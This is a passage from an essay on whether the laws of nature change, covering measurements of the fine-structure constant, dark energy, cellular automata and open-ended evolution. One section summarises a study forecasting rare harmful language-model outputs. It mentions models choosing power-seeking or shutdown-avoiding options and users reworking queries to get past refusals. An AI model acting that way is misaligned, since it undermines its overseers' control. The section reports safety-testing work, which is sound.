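
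Starting in 1999, the astronomer John Webb and his colleagues reported, based on observations with the Keck telescope in Hawaii, that α had been about 6 parts in a million smaller some ten billion years ago. They then added data from the Very Large Telescope in Chile, which sees more of the southern sky, and there α appeared to have been larger in the past. In 2011 they proposed that α varies from one side of the sky to the other. Other astronomers later found distortions in the wavelength scales of both telescopes' instruments that were large enough to produce much of the effect.

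A 2022 study used ESPRESSO, a newer instrument in Chile with far better calibration, to measure α in gas whose light took more than eight billion years to reach us. The result differed from today's value by 1.3 parts in a million, with an uncertainty of about 1.4, so there was no sign of change. One line of sight cannot rule out a variation across the sky, but the evidence for one is now weak.

Physicists use atomic clocks to test whether α is changing now. They compare two clocks whose ticking rates depend on α to different degrees, and check whether one drifts against the other. In 2023 a group at Germany's national metrology institute, using two transitions in a single ytterbium ion, measured a drift in α of 1.8 ± 2.5 parts in 10¹⁹ per year, which is consistent with no drift.

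| Method | Reach into the past | Rough limit on the total change in α | The same limit per year, if the change was steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic clocks | several years | a few parts in 10¹⁸ | a few parts in 10¹⁹ |
| Oklo | 1.8 billion years | 2 parts in 10⁸ | 1 part in 10¹⁷ |
| Quasar light (ESPRESSO) | over 8 billion years | a few parts in 10⁶ | a few parts in 10¹⁶ |

The clocks look like the best test by a wide margin in the last column, but that comparison assumes that α changes steadily, which means extrapolating from a few years to ten billion. At a steady rate, the change Webb originally reported would be about 6 parts in 10¹⁶ a year, roughly a thousand times the clocks' limit. If α changed early and then settled down, the clocks would show no change, and perhaps Oklo wouldn't either.

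### Reading the past with today's laws

Poincaré saw a difficulty for all tests of this kind. In a 1911 essay on the evolution of laws, he pointed out that people know the distant past only by applying present laws to its traces. Assuming that the laws were the same then seems to guarantee the conclusion that they were, but without that assumption people can no longer work out what happened.

Geologists date the Oklo reactor, for example, by the decay of uranium, and physicists calculate the number of neutrons from the other products of fission. At each step, they take some part of present-day physics for granted.

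Even so, assuming constancy did not guarantee that the results would fit together. If the other products had indicated an intense bombardment by neutrons while most of the samarium-149 had survived, that assumption would have led to a contradiction. The contradiction would not have shown which law or constant had changed, and the same problem arises with α and the quark masses. Using several methods helps, because the spacing of lines in quasar light does not depend on neutrons or on the age of a uranium deposit. Poincaré is right only about the case where everything changes at once in a coordinated way that leaves all the traces consistent. No measurement could detect such a change, so historical inferences would be wrong without anyone being able to tell.

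### Dark energy

The best recent evidence that something supposedly constant has changed comes from cosmology. Since 1998 astronomers have known that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they call the cause dark energy. The standard explanation is Einstein's cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that has the same density at all times.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to test this. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart. By measuring how large that distance looks at different epochs, astronomers can work out how fast the universe was expanding. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration published results from three years of data on about 15 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow, the data favoured a weakening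 dark energy over a constant one at 3.1 standard deviations, which chance would produce about once in 500 tries. Adding distances to exploding stars gave between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which catalogue the researchers used. Physicists normally want 5 before they claim a discovery. Later in 2025 a recalibration of the catalogue behind the highest figure lowered that figure to about 3.2.

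The result changes so much with the choice of catalogue that it may well come from an error in one of the catalogues. The fitted formula deserves caution too. It describes dark energy's behaviour with two adjustable numbers, and it was chosen for convenience, not derived from a theory. If taken literally, it implies that dark energy grew denser before it began to thin out, which simple theories of dark energy do not allow.

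The predicted future of the universe depends heavily on whether dark energy is constant. If it is, galaxies will go on accelerating away from one another forever. If it is fading, the acceleration may stop, and in some theories the universe eventually collapses. Cosmologists who project the expansion into the far future assume that dark energy is constant, but they have checked this over only part of the past.

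### Changing numbers and changing laws

If α or dark energy really has changed, many physicists would attribute the change to a field, a quantity with a value at every point in space, that drifts as the universe expands. Some have proposed that a single field causes both effects. The field would change according to an equation that stays the same.

Lange gives an example from accepted physics. Soon after the Big Bang, the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, was in a different state, so the forces between particles behaved differently. Today's laws for low energies did not hold then. They are what Poincaré meant by resultants, because they were always consequences of deeper laws and the state of that field.

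In *What Price Changing Laws of Nature?*, Sartenaer, Guay and Humphreys draw a related distinction between the numbers in a law and its form. The force needed to stretch a wire is proportional to the extension, and the constant of proportionality is larger for stiffer wires, but nobody says each wire obeys a different law. If the force instead grew with the square of the extension, the law would be different. By this standard, a drift in α changes a number in the laws of electromagnetism without changing the laws.

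Lange challenges the idea of temporary laws by asking how to define the period in which each one holds. Suppose the force between his imaginary electrons changed at the same moment that the temperature of the universe fell below three million billion degrees. If the universe had cooled to that temperature sooner, two electrons just afterwards would have felt the old force if the old law lasts until the universe reaches a certain age, but the new force if it lasts until the universe reaches a certain temperature.

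Something has to determine which answer is right, most obviously a law that sets the expiry date. That law would have been in force all along, so it is an eternal law that mentions time, and it makes the two "temporary" laws redundant.

A defender might propose that when the universe reaches a certain age, chance decides which of two laws will hold, with a 50% probability for each. Nothing settles the matter before then, so the resulting law seems truly new. Lange answers that a law must still hold under every supposition consistent with it. If the other law might have resulted had later events been different, the law that did result fails this requirement. The argument is ingenious, but it will persuade only people who already share his strict view of what laws must withstand, and he admits that it begs the question against Lewis.

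Sartenaer and colleagues expand on that weakness by imagining a world where masses attract each other until some date and repel each other ever after. Lewis's best summary of that world's history would contain both rules and the date, because listing all the exceptions to either rule would take forever. They conclude that a follower of Lewis can easily accept changing laws. Armstrong's followers would find it harder, since they would need either a second kind of necessity linking laws to laws, or properties tied to particular times.

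But a summary with two rules and a date is very hard to tell apart from Lange's single law that mentions time. Both sides agree on the description but disagree about how to divide it up, and no measurement of α could settle that.

### Laws as habits

Some thinkers have wanted laws to change because they wanted to explain them, a reason that has little to do with measurement. In the 1880s the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that every law of physics needs an explanation. As El Nabolsy (2020) explains in *Freedom Giving Birth to Order*, Peirce supposed that the universe began with little or no order and that laws are habits, tendencies to repeat what has happened before, which grew stricter over time. In his view, laws are still not perfectly strict, and on extremely rare occasions something departs very slightly from a law by "absolute chance", which has no further explanation.

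Peirce took encouragement from the physics of gases, where the steady relation between pressure and volume results from the disorderly motion of many molecules. He thought other laws might arise from looser ones in the same way. Borrowing from Darwin, he also suggested that systems with bad habits are destroyed, leaving those with good habits. As El Nabolsy notes, Peirce never said how to measure which habits are fitter, and a world that acquires habits must already have some tendency to acquire them.

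Peirce also made the checkable claim that the more precisely anyone measures a law, the more certainly irregular departures from it will appear. For α, the apparent departures have instead shrunk as instruments improved. He could reply that the remaining departures are smaller still, but he gave no figure that would let anyone prove him wrong.

The electric attraction between an electron and a proton is about 10³⁹ times stronger than their gravitational attraction. The age of the universe, measured in the time light takes to cross a distance about the size of a proton, is roughly the same number. In 1937 the British physicist Dirac proposed that the two numbers are connected. Since the universe keeps getting older, he reasoned, the ratio of the forces must grow too, and he concluded that gravity weakens in inverse proportion to the age of the universe.

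Under Dirac's rule, gravity in a universe 13.8 billion years old would now be losing about 7 parts in 10¹¹ of its strength each year. Physicists who bounce lasers off reflectors on the Moon have shown that any change is smaller than about 1 part in 10¹³ a year, so the predicted rate is hundreds of times too high. Robert Dicke found a better explanation of the coincidence in 1961. Living observers need elements that stars make, so they appear when the universe is about as old as a typical star gets. The lifetime of a star depends on the same ratio of forces. Dirac had mistaken a fact about when observers exist for a permanent law. Even if he had been right, his rule tying gravity's strength to the universe's age would itself have been an eternal law in Lange's sense.

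### Universes with offspring

Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection has a measure of fitness, which Peirce's theory lacks. In *Time, laws, and the future of cosmology*, Smolin (2014) explains that he came to it through string theory, an attempt to unify the forces of nature that turned out to permit a vast number of sets of laws. He wanted to know how our universe came to have one particular set, and biology was the only science he could think of that explained such delicate adjustments.

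The theory assumes that a black hole gives rise to a new expanding universe instead of ending in a point of infinite density. At each birth, the roughly 27 adjustable numbers in the standard theory of particles change by small random amounts. Universes that make more black holes have more offspring, so after many generations most universes have numbers close to a peak in black-hole production. Smolin estimates that our universe has about 10¹⁸ black holes. If it is typical, most small changes to its numbers should reduce that total, and he counts at least a dozen changes that plausibly would. Carbon and oxygen, for example, help to cool the clouds of gas in which massive stars form, and massive stars are the main source of black holes.

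One objection is that a lumpier early universe would have produced far more black holes directly. Smolin replies that, in the simplest theory of how the universe first expanded, the number that controls lumpiness also controls size, so a lumpier universe would be exponentially smaller and make fewer black holes in total. In more complicated theories, lumpiness and size can vary independently, so he predicts that the simplest theory is right.

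Smolin's best-known prediction concerns neutron stars, the dense remnants of dead stars, which collapse into black holes if they are too heavy. The mass of a particle called the strange quark affects how heavy they can get but has little influence on anything else that matters for black holes. Selection should therefore have given the quark a mass that makes neutron stars collapse easily. According to *The Singular Universe and the Reality of Time* (Unger and Smolin, 2015), Smolin first used a maximum of 1.6 times the mass of the Sun for neutron stars, then raised it to 2 when nuclear physicists widened the range of their calculations. By then astronomers had measured a neutron star at 1.97 solar masses.

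Since then astronomers have measured one neutron star at 2.08 solar masses, with an uncertainty of 0.07, and another at 2.35, with an uncertainty of 0.17. Neither measurement excludes a limit of 2 by itself, but the prediction now looks more likely wrong than right. Smolin deserves credit for making a prediction that could fail, though less credit if it survives, because the limit has already been raised once, from 1.6 to 2.

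The tests of α do not count against the theory, because its constants change only when a universe is born. Unger argues for a similar position on more philosophical grounds, holding that laws were changeable in the extreme heat of the early universe and became stable as it cooled. The results from Oklo, the quasars and the clocks are consistent with both versions but do not favor either over eternal laws, which would produce the same results. Anyone extending a pattern across the observable past would therefore do the same calculation whether they thought laws were eternal or changeable in these ways.

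### The meta-law dilemma

If the laws of physics change according to a rule, that meta-law is fixed, and we still have to explain why nature has this meta-law and not another. If they change without a rule, nobody can explain the change, although the reason for supposing that laws change was to explain them. Unger and Smolin call this the conundrum of the meta-laws and do not claim to have solved it.

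Smolin first answers that a meta-law may be weak and work by chance, as in cosmological natural selection, where the small changes at the birth of each universe are random. This makes the meta-law less mysterious, because it contains much less detail than the laws it explains. But it is still a fixed rule, so Poincaré could have accepted the whole theory and called our universe's constants resultants.

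His second answer is that the choice of meta-law may not matter. Any ordinary computer can imitate any other if it has the right program and enough memory, and Smolin suggests that a wide class of meta-laws might be equivalent in a similar way. Nobody would then need to explain why nature uses a particular one. His evidence is a simple equation for a large grid of numbers, from which he can recover simplified forms of several known theories, including Einstein's theory of gravity. This makes the idea worth pursuing but falls well short of showing that all reasonable meta-laws are equivalent.

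Smolin has also tried to abolish the distinction between a law and the state of the world it acts on. In one model the whole universe is again a grid of numbers, *X*, and each new grid follows from the previous two:

*X*ₙ = 2*X*ₙ₋₁ − *X*ₙ₋₂ + [*X*ₙ₋₁, *X*ₙ₋₂]

The bracket is the difference between multiplying the two grids in one order and in the other. For some starting grids, part of the information changes very slowly and part changes fast. Over short periods the slow part behaves like a law and the fast part like a state that obeys it, but over long enough periods everything changes. Smolin concedes that the equation is a fixed rule, and argues that a few natural requirements leave almost no choice about its form. He also concedes that the question "why these laws?" has become "why these initial conditions?". An intelligence like Laplace's could calculate all the later grids from the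 first two.

Smolin's most radical proposal is closer to Peirce's view. Quantum theory gives only the chances of different outcomes, and physicists expect those chances to be the same next year because they believe in a timeless law. In *Think About Nature*, Smolin (2013) suggests instead a "principle of precedence", under which the outcome of a measurement is picked at random from the outcomes of similar earlier ones. This gives the usual statistics when there are many precedents, but a truly new kind of system would behave unpredictably until it had enough of them. Laboratories that build quantum computers might create such systems. Experimenters laughed when Smolin told them this, because the first run of any new experiment gives random-looking results anyway.

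The proposal is testable in principle, but it depends heavily on what "similar" means. Every measurement resembles earlier ones in some respects and differs in others, if only in its date. As with Goodman's grue, somebody has to specify which resemblances count, and a rule for doing so would look very much like a timeless law.

Unger instead denies that causes need laws. On his view, one event can bring about another without any general rule, and laws appear only once nature has settled into stable kinds of things that behave in repeated ways. This would allow a change of laws to have a cause even though no meta-law governed it. El Nabolsy objects that if the early universe had no stable kinds of things, it is unclear what had these causal powers, or what made one such thing different from another. He also thinks that Smolin gives up more physics than he needs to. Smolin believes that evolving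 laws require a single universal time, contrary to the usual reading of Einstein's relativity, in which observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. But relativity already puts causes before their effects for every observer, so if a parent universe causes its offspring, their order is settled without a universal time.

There may also be a third option in the dilemma. In one of his objections to Poincaré, Lange observes that every change of law could follow a principle that stays fixed during that change. That principle could itself change at another time under a further principle, and so on without end. Every change would then have an explanation, and nothing would be permanent. The series never reaches a final explanation, but a single eternal law does not explain itself either. A forecaster in such a world could rely on the rules currently in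 force, but would need to know the principle governing their change to tell how long they would last.

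## Simple programs with known rules

Physicists can never be certain that the laws they have found are permanent or complete. A programmer can build a small world in which both are certain. The simplest such worlds are one-dimensional cellular automata. Each consists of a row of black or white cells and a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. All the cells update at the same time, and the rule never changes.

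Three cells can show eight colour patterns and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The British-American scientist Stephen Wolfram, who began studying them in the early 1980s, numbered them from 0 to 255. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. If a cell's left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour was black. If its left neighbour was black, it becomes black only when it and its right neighbour were both white. From a single black cell, the two rules give:

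| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | □□□□■□□□□ | □□□□■□□□□ |
| 1 | □□□■□■□□□ | □□□■■■□□□ |
| 2 | □□■□□□■□□ | □□■■□□■□□ |
| 3 | □■□■□■□■□ | □■■□■■■■□ |
| 4 | ■□□□□□□□■ | ■■□□■□□□■ |

Over many steps, Rule 90 produces nested triangles. Rule 30 produces some regular stripes on the left, but most of its pattern looks random.

Anyone can work out the colour of a distant cell in Rule 90 without drawing the pattern. A cell is black if an odd number of paths lead to it from the original black cell, where each step of a path goes down one row and one cell to the left or right. A path of *t* steps with *r* moves to the right ends 2*r* − *t* cells to the right of the centre, and there are *t*!/(*r*!(*t* − *r*)!) such paths. By a nineteenth-century theorem, this number is odd exactly when *r*, written in binary, has a 1 only in places where *t* also has a 1.

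One million in binary is 11110100001001000000. If *r* is 524,288, which in binary is a 1 followed by nineteen zeros, its only 1 lines up with a 1 in *t*, so the cell 48,576 places to the right of the centre is black at step one million. Adding one to *r* puts a 1 at the end, where *t* has a 0, so the cell two places further right is white. Using the formula means comparing twenty digits, whereas drawing the pattern up to that step would take about a trillion cell updates.

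Knowing a program's rule does not always make it possible to work out its past. Under Rule 90, an all-white row and an all-black row both produce an all-white row, so someone who saw only the result could not tell which row preceded it. The equations of planetary motion, by contrast, can be used to calculate past positions as well as future ones.

### Computational irreducibility

Nobody has found a formula for Rule 30. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column directly below the starting cell: whether it ever begins to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether anyone can find the colour at step *n* in fewer than about *n* operations. Running the rule directly takes about *n*² cell updates. In the first billion steps, the column does not become periodic, and it contains 500,025,038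 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones.

Wolfram's third question is about computational irreducibility. He calls a process irreducible if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run every step. He strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible but has no proof. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, gave a stricter definition, which requires any method of finding the *n*th state to follow the same path as the simulation. They proved that no method can find the *n*th state of such a process faster than simulating it. Showing that a particular process meets the definition is much harder.

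Mathematicians have proved several smaller results about Rule 30. In 1986 Erica Jen showed that no two of its columns can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that two adjacent columns determine the whole pattern to their left, because the rule can also be run sideways. If both columns repeated from some step onwards, every column to their left would repeat from that step too. But a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than one period and then turns black when the edge of the pattern arrives, so it cannot have been repeating.

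This argument does not work for a single column. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that when Rule 30 starts from a finite number of black cells, no column settles permanently on one colour. Rule 90 lacks this property. If it starts with only two black cells, one on each side of a white cell, the white cell stays white for ever. As of September 2026, nobody had ruled out the next simplest case for Rule 30, a column that eventually repeats every two steps.

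*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some simple shortcuts for predicting the centre column of Rule 30. Under Rule 150, a close relative, the colour of a cell next to the centre depends only on whether the step number, in binary, ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. A machine with very few internal states could find the colour by reading the digits from right to left. Any machine that predicts the centre column of Rule 30 in this way would need at least 8,191 states. The result does not rule out larger machines or other kinds of shortcut.

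The near-equality of black and white cells over a billion steps is also still only a trend. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that each later cell has an even chance of being black if the starting row is random, but the proof does not apply to a starting row with a single black cell.

Wolfram gives two reasons for caution about such trends, both involving patterns that broke even though the rules behind them never changed. One automaton with four colours has a centre column that looks random for about 250 steps and then stays the same colour for at least a million. A standard formula for counting prime numbers overestimates the total in every case anyone has computed, and the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan thought it always would. Mathematicians have since proved that it underestimates the total somewhere below 10³¹⁷.

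A long search that finds no shortcut is also weak evidence that none exists. Until the 1990s mathematicians assumed that nobody could compute a distant digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, but in 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way. His method still takes at least about *n* operations for the *n*th digit, so it does not refute the idea that the digits are hard to compute.

### Questions no procedure can answer

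Some questions about programs have no general solution, fast or slow. The best-known is whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever, which is called the halting problem. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no procedure gives the correct answer in every case.

Suppose a program, the checker, could always correctly determine whether any program would stop on a given input. A programmer could use it to build a second program that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to test whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is yes, the second program runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When given its own text, the second program therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. This contradicts the assumption that the checker is always right, so no such checker can exist.

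The halting problem applies to Rule 110 because the rule is universal, meaning it can run any computer program if given a suitable starting row. A programmer can choose the row so that a particular arrangement of cells appears if and only if the program stops. No procedure can tell, for every starting row, whether the arrangement ever appears, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. It may still be easy to answer this question for many individual rows.

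The colour of a cell at step one million can still be found by running the rule a million times. Turing's result concerns the unlimited future, while irreducibility concerns the time needed to reach a given step. Universality alone does not prove irreducibility, because a universal machine might waste most of its steps and leave room for a shortcut. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) gives a strict definition of irreducibility and notes that nobody has rigorously shown that Rule 110 meets it.

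We can know a rule that covers many steps of a program at once without knowing whether the program ever stops. According to the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built an AI system that found such rules for 11 Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A proof-checking program confirmed the proofs of these rules, but the researchers still do not know whether any of the 11 machines ever stops.

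Even Laplace's intelligence, which could do any calculation, could not calculate the answer to every question about the unlimited future of Rule 110. This does not support the open view, because the rule and the starting row fix the colour of every cell at every step.

### Predictions about blocks

Forecasters seldom need every detail. An engineer can work out the pressure of a gas without knowing where each molecule is. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether automata also become easier to predict through coarse-graining, which means describing a system by averages or blocks instead of in fine detail.

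They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and gave each possible block a label. Some blocks shared a label, so the labels contained less information than the cells. They then looked for a new rule for updating the labels. For every possible starting row, running the old rule for *N* steps and then labelling the blocks had to give exactly the same result as labelling the blocks first and running the new rule for one step.

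Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row of cells into blocks of three and labelled a block black only if all three cells were black. The labels then follow Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A solid black region therefore loses one block from each end every three steps. A region nine blocks wide will contain no completely black blocks after 15 steps, whatever the other cells do.

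Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. The new rule can be as complicated as the old one, so such a description does not necessarily make a rule predictable. One description of Rule 110, for instance, only reduces 64 possible blocks to 63 labels. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these four with left and right, black and white, or both exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed on these rules only because they ran out of computing power.

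Rule 110 has a predictable description, but only a trivial one. The block white-black-white-black-white can occur in the starting row but never afterwards. Labelling that block "black" and every other block "white" therefore gives the correct but useless forecast that every block after the starting row will be white.

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 colours. Its designers had left part of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having cells keep their colour. They could then describe pairs of cells with four labels that never change. These labels track three kinds of lasting structure, so a forecaster can predict where those structures will be at any later time, even though there are other questions about the automaton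 that no general method can answer.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks irreducibility makes complex systems hopeless to predict. It helps less if someone needs a particular quantity, since that may not be the one that becomes simple. Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough, but part of their evidence relies on blocks that never recur, as in the trivial description of Rule 110.

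### Rare answers from a neural network

A neural network is also a program with known rules. It turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, and its developers can read every number it uses, including the adjustable ones, called weights. A language model is a network that calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, usually picks a piece at random according to those probabilities, and repeats.

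Predicting one of these calculations is hard in much the way that predicting Rule 30 is. Nobody knows a general way to get a network's answer to an arbitrary question without running the network or doing a comparable amount of work, though nobody has proved that no such way exists. The halting problem is not the source of this difficulty, because each calculation has a fixed length.

Developers can still ask coarser questions, such as how often a model will give dangerous answers. They might test it on a thousand queries before release, while users later send billions, so a failure too rare to appear in the test may happen every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, introduces a way to forecast such failures.

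For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a single refusal, because a query that the model nearly always refuses may still occasionally produce the behaviour. They then work out how the highest probability in a set grows with the number of queries. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, they find that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to follow a power law in *n*, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. They fit this line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to larger *n*.

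Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves as the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

The straight line has some mathematical support. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three known shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the test scores and extends that curve. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

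| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set risk level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The first three rows concern requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The last row concerns whether system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, lead it to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The two methods use the same test results but can make vastly different predictions about rare cases, much as the two formulas for 2, 4, 8 and 16 give different values after the fourth.

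An average error of 1.7 means a factor of about 50, but most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of harmful answers were within a factor of ten. Their method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

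In most of their tests on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a specific sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

Researchers tested the method on query sets up to about a thousand times larger than the samples they started from. They think it would extend to billions of queries, but testing that would have cost too much. The forecasts also depend on later queries being of the same kind as the test queries. This condition can easily fail, because people who want dangerous information can study a model's refusals and change what they ask.

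## Evolution and the search for new functions

The programmer of a cellular automaton decides at the start which colours a cell can have, and running the program never adds another. Kauffman thinks evolution is different because it keeps adding to what living things can do. With the mathematicians Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, he used this idea to argue that no law fixes the course of evolution.

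*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (Kauffman, 2013) starts from what physicists need before they can predict anything, using the example of seven billiard balls on a table. The edges of the table and the positions and momenta of the balls define all the states the balls could be in, which physicists call the phase space. A physicist who knows the edges and the starting values can solve Newton's equations for the path of every ball. Kauffman says that the laws "entail" what happens, meaning that the paths follow from the laws as a conclusion follows from its premises. This is also true of chaotic systems, because chaotic planets still move through a space of positions and speeds that astronomers can describe in advance. Quantum theory may not determine single outcomes, but it still determines which outcomes are possible.

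In evolution, the quantities that matter are functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping counts as its function, because it helps keep the animal alive. Functions can change. The swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets a fish hover without rising or sinking, evolved from the lungs of early fish. Feathers kept animals warm before they helped any animal fly, and bones from the jaws of ancient vertebrates became part of the middle ear.

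Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, ask whether anyone could name every change of this kind that might happen just to humans in the next three million years. They answer no, because nobody could list all the environments in which selection might act, or know when the list was complete. Kauffman gives the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. He says the uses are indefinite in number and have no natural order, and concludes that no algorithm could list them. For evolution to happen, some molecule in a bacterium only has to acquire a new use that helps the bacterium survive. Biologists learn which use mattered only after selection has favoured it.

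Each new function also makes others possible. Once fish had swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside one. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm to evolve but does not cause it to. The bladder acts like the table's edges, except that nobody knows which of its features will matter to the worm until the worm lives there. Biologists therefore lack both the variables for their equations and the boundary conditions needed to solve them. Longo and colleagues conclude that no law entails the evolution of life, though they allow that physics may fully explain how an existing heart works.

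Longo and colleagues also give a more mathematical reason, which is that evolution has no constants of the kind physicists use to build a phase space. These constants are quantities, such as energy, that stay the same while a system changes, and they let physicists describe even an infinite space in a few words. In evolution, even an ordinary cell division produces two cells with different mixtures of proteins. Physicists can handle systems in which the number of particles changes, but Longo and colleagues argue that a new electron is exactly like every other electron, whereas a new organ has properties that nobody had listed in advance.

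### From "no list" to "no law"

Kauffman often supports the argument by counting proteins. Amino acids come in 20 kinds, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins 200 amino acids long. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, imagine all 10⁸⁰ particles in the universe each making one of these proteins every 10⁻⁴³ seconds, and say that making them all would take 10³⁷ times the age of the universe. Their own figures give about 10¹²⁰ times, because the universe has lasted about 10⁶⁰ of those intervals and could have made only 10¹⁴⁰ proteins. On either figure, most possible complex things will never exist, and which ones do depends on history.

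A huge number of possibilities can still be easy to specify. The phrase "every chain of 200 amino acids" covers all 10²⁶⁰ proteins. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* treats life's failure to explore every possibility as central to the claim that life obeys no fixed set of equations and keeps creating new rules. But this failure alone doesn't establish the claim, as an example from Longo and colleagues themselves shows. Cooling glass settles into one of a vast number of arrangements and never visits the rest, yet physicists can describe them all in one unchanging space.

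The argument therefore has to rest on uses, where it has a gap. An algorithm can list things that have no natural order, just as a dictionary lists words alphabetically. A program could print every possible string of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest. Every use of a screwdriver that anyone will ever describe in English would eventually appear, surrounded by nonsense. Kauffman and Roli say that the symbols for future uses do not exist yet, but people can spell new words with old letters. The program cannot pick out the descriptions that will turn out to be true and useful. This seriously limits forecasting, but it does not prevent the program from writing the list.

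Kauffman and Roli also consider the objection that Laplace's intelligence would not need a list of functions because it would track atoms. If the laws fixed where every atom in a fish's descendants would be, they would also fix whether those descendants had sacs of gas inside them, whatever the sacs were called. They begin their reply, "we are clearly referring to human impossibility." This concedes most of the determinist's position, since Laplace never thought that humans could do the calculation. They add that people lack not only precise data but also knowledge of which functions will be relevant, which Laplace could have accepted too.

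An explanation at one level does not stop laws at another level from applying. A chess program may move its queen because a bishop threatens it, while every circuit in the computer obeys the laws of physics. The same point answers one argument that evolution cannot be just a very rare path through the space of physical states. The argument is that no such path can exist because explanations in living things point upwards, from a part such as the heart to selection acting on the whole organism. Hearts do exist because pumping blood helped animals survive, and a list of atomic positions would explain that poorly, but this does not rule out such a path.

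Quantum theory gives Longo and colleagues a better argument for an open future. They point out that some mutations may begin with quantum events that nothing fixes beforehand. If so, the laws and the present state allow more than one future for life. But this openness comes from physics, as it does in the decay of a radium atom, and would exist even if somebody could list every function in advance.

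*Biocosmology* (2022) distinguishes the claim that biologists cannot write deterministic laws to predict how biological complexity develops from the stronger claim that no such law exists even in principle. The evidence supports only the weaker claim. According to *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks*, the physical and chemical mechanisms of life have stayed largely the same for about four billion years, while evolution has kept producing new forms with no clear sign of running out. Laplace could accept this, because fixed rules can keep producing new arrangements.

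### A machine whose relevant variables nobody can foresee

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, tests Kauffman's idea mathematically. He assumes that a system's microscopic states are known and its laws never change, then asks whether anyone could state in advance which variables a coarser description will need.

In principle, an observer could list every variable that will ever matter in a finite deterministic system. A coarse description sorts the system's microscopic states into groups, and there are only finitely many ways to do that. Ten states, for example, can be grouped in 115,975 ways. The system also eventually returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself, so the observer would only have to follow it until it starts repeating.

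An infinite system has more possible groupings than even an endless list could hold, so no rule can generate them all. Palessandro gives this result little weight because most of those groupings would have no physical meaning. He therefore builds an example in which the list of useful variables is known from the start.

Imagine an endless row of switches, each permanently set to 0 or 1, and a display that shows one digit. At each step, a control mechanism either copies the setting of one switch to the display or makes the display show 0. Predicting the display requires knowing a switch's setting only if the mechanism will copy it.

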